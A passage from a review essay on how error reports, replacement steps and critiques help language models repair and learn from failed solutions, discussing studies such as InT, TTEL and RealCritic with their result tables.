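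*Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) gives a good example of what an explanation adds. In it, a program reads share prices in order and tracks the best profit from buying once and selling later. Proving the program correct requires an invariant, a claim that stays true throughout the loop. The author mistakenly wrote that the best profit so far is at least as high as the profit from any pair of days in the whole list.

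The proof checker reports the line and the message "invariant not satisfied before loop". This locates the failure but doesn't show the author what to change. A counterexample shows the mistake. With prices of 5, 3 and 7, the program's recorded best profit is still 0 before the loop starts, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 would earn 2. The invariant should therefore cover only the days the program has already read.

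None of these experiments compares how the same author does with a first-error report and with a full list. Dong's test of a more thorough code review was also inconclusive, because the improvement after one revision could have been due to chance. The advantage of lists in the table of repair rounds still comes mostly from arithmetic rather than experiments.

### A replacement for the first wrong step

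A checker can also write the correction itself. In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model compared its failed solution with a reference solution, listed the wrong steps, and wrote a replacement for the first wrong step. It then deleted everything from that step onwards and continued from the replacement.

One argument for correcting only the first error is that a failed solution can't succeed until that error is gone. Another is that later errors often follow from it, so they may disappear when the model rewrites the rest. The first argument is too strong if the first error is only a typo, but the second fits how models repair their work.

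The test of the method used 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, had failed in all 128 attempts. The model then made 32 more attempts from each of several starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| The steps before the first error | 31 | 0.07% |
| The same steps and the original error | 29 | 0.07% |
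| The same steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| The same steps and a replacement written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |
| As above, but a larger model wrote the replacement | 101 | 2.87% |

Cutting the solution at the first error didn't help at all here, although it had helped PaLM 2, probably because the two models made different kinds of mistakes. PaLM 2 had slipped on tasks it could often do, so a second try from the first error was enough. The small Qwen model lacked an idea the problem required, and it went wrong again until someone supplied a better step.

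Much of that help came from the reference solution. The researchers discarded replacement steps that contained the final answer, but a good next step can still reveal much of the method. They also compared the replacements with the opening of the reference solution on 176 problems that the model had failed even with a hint. The model solved 11 when given the opening and its own valid steps, 18 when given a replacement step instead of the opening, and 25 when given both.

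*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to a full list. GPT-6 Astra reads a failed solution, quotes every error that the author didn't correct, including those that depend on earlier errors, and writes a minimal replacement for each. It also records whether the text before each replacement still contains an error. In the pen-shop answer, the entry for step 4 would record that it does. Correcting the subtraction in that step while keeping 182 and 90 would not help.

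### Repairing or starting again

An author can also start again. For a model this takes little effort, so a report is useful only if repairing the work gives a better result than a fresh attempt with the same amount of computation.

In the experiment by Min and colleagues, writing new solutions seemed to work better than repairing wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten new solutions for each problem, and the researchers used the detector's scores as grades to choose among them. With the best way of combining the scores, the chosen solution was right 35.2% of the time, compared with 19.9% for repair with marked phrases. But the model wrote at most three solutions when repairing, so the experiment doesn't show which method works better for the same effort.

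Chitale, Madhavan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Error Localization*, did count the effort. Their method, TTEL, keeps the valid opening of a failed answer:

1. The model writes an answer and receives feedback, which can be a fixed message or the result of running the code.
2. The method computes how probable the model finds each part of its answer with the feedback in view, and how probable without it.
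3. It uses the differences to locate the step where the answer went wrong.
4. It deletes everything from there on and has the model write a new ending.

The method can therefore work out a location from feedback that doesn't contain one. With it, Qwen3-8B solved 71.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, within 64 attempts. It generated 360,400 tokens, compared with 735,000 for 64 independent attempts. The method also did better than the others on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

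This fits the InT results better than it may seem to. Keeping the valid steps didn't help the small Qwen model solve more of the hardest problems, but it left the model less to write. If the model can sometimes solve a problem, shorter attempts let it try more often with the same compute.

Other systems also cut and continue, but they choose where to cut differently. *MedEvo* (2026), which trains models on medical questions, audits the model's reasoning where its uncertainty jumps and keeps the steps before the "first consequential error", so a harmless slip doesn't cause good work to be discarded. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has a model write one complete thought at a time, and finds that the model then locates its own errors more reliably than in ordinary unstructured reasoning.

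All these methods need a way to tell when an answer should be left alone. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that making a model reconsider every answer to grade-school problems often reduced its accuracy, because the interruption disturbed reasoning that was already correct. A reliable verdict on whether an answer is correct is therefore useful even if it doesn't locate the error, since repairs can then be limited to the answers that need them.

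### Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

A natural way to score a report meant to help the author is to check whether the author's next version is right. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle. A model reads a solution, writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. The test covers five sets of maths problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions.

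CriticBench, an earlier test, counted a critique as good if its verdict was correct. Human readers judged 32% of its critiques with a correct verdict to be of low quality, and 78% of those with a wrong verdict to be of high quality. In this sample, then, a correct verdict was no sign of a useful critique.

Of the models that Tang and colleagues tested, only o1-mini improved its own solutions by criticising them. It also gained the most from criticising other models' solutions. The other models tested were ordinary language models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and some ended up with worse answers than they started with.

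With this kind of score, a model can get full credit for its critique even if it ignores the flawed solution and solves the problem from scratch. The researchers adjusted the prompt and added a check to limit this. Because the same model writes both the critique and the correction, a low score could mean that it found the wrong flaw or that it found the right one but couldn't fix it.

Training can use the same measure as a reward. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first trains a critic on example critiques written with access to the results of running the code. The critic then comments on new programs, and a separate model revises each one using those comments. The critic's reward depends on whether the revised code works when run, so nobody has to label the critiques. RefCritic, the maths critic described earlier, also earned part of its reward from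 successful revisions.

Training a critic this way doesn't directly reward a full list of flaws. If one comment is enough for the second model to fix a program, further comments add no reward, and misleading ones reduce it. The critic should learn to write whatever helps that model. A comment that one model understands may be too brief for a person, and a complete correction may help a weak model but teach a student very little.

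### Helping the author do better next time

Sometimes the repaired work matters less than what the author learns from repairing it. Yang, Bai and colleagues wrote their replacement steps mainly so that the small Qwen model could learn from them. They collected 1,076 hard problems on which a replacement had led to at least one correct solution, and trained the model to reproduce its own valid steps followed by the replacement. They then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers.

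The researchers tested several versions of the first stage on 235 problems. The model solved 202 after training on the valid steps and the replacement, 162 after training on the replacement alone, and 111 after training on the whole corrected solution. They suspect that copying a complete solution discourages the model from exploring other ways to finish.

The table compares the final models on four sets of competition problems. Two are scored on single attempts, and two allow eight attempts. The averages leave out performance on the training problems, which the paper's own averages include.

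| Training | Average score on the four tests |
|---|---|
| None | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.0 |
| Copying reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 21.2 |
| Copying its own full rewrites, then reinforcement learning | 28.7 |
| Replacement steps, then reinforcement learning | 34.9 |

The model therefore learned more from a correction at one step than from a complete reference answer. The advantage over plain reinforcement learning is about 3 points, so most of the improvement over the original model came from the reinforcement learning. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) also concentrates training on one critical step, but for models that use tools. It reports better results than other reinforcement learning methods with similar amounts of sampling.

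Language teachers marking essays can similarly correct every error or only a few kinds, such as errors in verb tense. A student may learn more from a few corrections that she has time to think about, but she may also assume that whatever the teacher left unmarked is right. Counting repair rounds doesn't show which approach is better, because the teacher cares more about the next essay than about this one. The InT results don't show it either, because a student, unlike a model, can get tired or discouraged when given too many corrections.
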